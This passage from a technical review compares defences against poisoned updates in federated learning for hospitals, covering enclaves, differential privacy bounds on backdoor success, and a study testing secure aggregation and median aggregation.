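Enclaves, which CrowdGuard uses to test models on clients' machines, can also run at the server. In *Byzantine-Robust and Privacy-Preserving Framework for FedML* (2021), clients encrypt their updates with a key shared only with the enclave. The enclave decrypts them, applies a robust rule and releases the result. It can use any rule, including the median, without slow arithmetic on hidden numbers.

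Clients have to trust the enclave instead of the server's operator. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains that the chip produces a signed report containing a fingerprint of the running program, and clients can check that this fingerprint matches the program they agreed on. The signature depends on the manufacturer's key. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, for example with the Foreshadow attack on Intel's chips in 2018.

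An operator could also restart an enclave from an old saved state, perhaps to repeat the random choice of clients until the operator liked the result. *DIST-FL* (2026) guards against this by spreading the work over several servers and recording each choice in a separate enclave. Loading large models into enclaves can take a long time.

In DiverseFL, the method in *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020), each client also gives the enclave a small sample of its data before training, with the same mix of labels as its full dataset. In every round, the enclave computes an update from that sample and checks whether the client's own update is similar. This suits a children's hospital, because the enclave checks the hospital's update against one computed from its own patients' data rather than everyone else's.

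But DiverseFL assumes that the samples sent to its enclave are clean. If someone mislabelled tumours in a hospital's scans before training began, the sample would contain the same false labels as the rest of the data, and the poisoned update would match the one the enclave computes from the sample. The method is better at catching software that tampers with updates after training begins. The hospital would also need a legal basis for sending patients' scans to the enclave.

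### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects clients by adding random noise, so that nobody can tell from the finished model whether a particular client took part. It also limits what a malicious client can achieve. Suppose $M(D)$ is the model trained with a certain group of clients, and $M(D')$ the model trained with one client added or removed. For any set $S$ of possible models, the method must guarantee

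$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. To achieve this, the server or the clients first clip each update to a maximum length, then add noise in proportion to that length.

Let $S$ be the set of models with a particular backdoor, and suppose training produces such a model by accident 1% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and ignoring $\delta$, malicious clients can raise that chance to at most 2.7% if there is one of them, and about 20% if there are three. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the formula does not rule out a single attacker succeeding every time.

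The privacy guarantee may also be too narrow to limit poisoning by a whole hospital. Hospitals usually want to protect individual patients, so they may choose only enough noise to hide one patient's record. That limits the effect of one false record, but a malicious hospital can alter thousands. Hiding a whole hospital takes more noise, which affects the average more in a small federation. The same amount of noise in the sum is 100 times larger in an average over ten clients than in one over 1,000. If the clients add the noise themselves, a malicious client can also skip the clipping, and secure aggregation would prevent the server from noticing.

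Noise alone was also a poor defence in the tests of FLAME and in Nayak's experiment. *RAIN* (2026) therefore combines differential privacy with a separate robust rule, which two servers compute. It points out that most robust rules look for agreement among visible updates or follow each client over time. Noise makes agreement harder to find, and a server cannot follow clients whose updates are anonymous.

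Raggio and colleagues did not test differential privacy, because radiotherapy doses depend on accurate values at every point of the scan.

### Two defences that never ran together

Raggio and colleagues tested secure aggregation and the median. With secure aggregation, the attack that identified training scans scored between 0.23 and 0.56 at the four hospitals. The quality of the synthetic scans hardly changed, and the researchers measured no extra overhead. They describe the scores as near random, but 0.23 is well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. An attacker who knew to reverse its guesses at that hospital would have scored 0.77. The hospital had only 15 patients, so the low score may be due to chance.

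To test the median, they replaced one hospital's scans with noise. When the hospital with the most patients sent pure noise, the average error at the other hospitals was between 740 and 790 Hounsfield units under plain averaging. On this scale, which measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, water is 0 and air is −1,000. The median reduced the error to between 85 and 131, close to the 87 to 119 without an attack. When only 10% of the signal was noise, the median had no consistent advantage, perhaps because the poisoned scans differed from the rest no more than scans from another machine would.

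No reported experiment combined secure aggregation with the median. The tests of secure aggregation used plain averaging, and the paper does not mention secure aggregation in the tests of the median. The version of secure aggregation tested gives the server only the sum of the updates, from which it cannot work out their median. For example, four updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 have the same sum as four updates of 1.5, but the medians are 1.05 and 1.5.

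Raggio and colleagues call the two defences complementary, and they do address different threats, but the results do not show that a hospital can have both protections at once. With this software, the four hospitals would have to choose between protection from the server and protection from one another.

ABBR would be fast enough for the four hospitals, at about ten seconds a round for four clients and an 11-million-parameter model, but it cannot compute a median. Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker, so four hospitals are too few. An enclave that decrypts the four updates and takes their median is probably the simplest solution, if the hospitals are willing to trust the chip's manufacturer.
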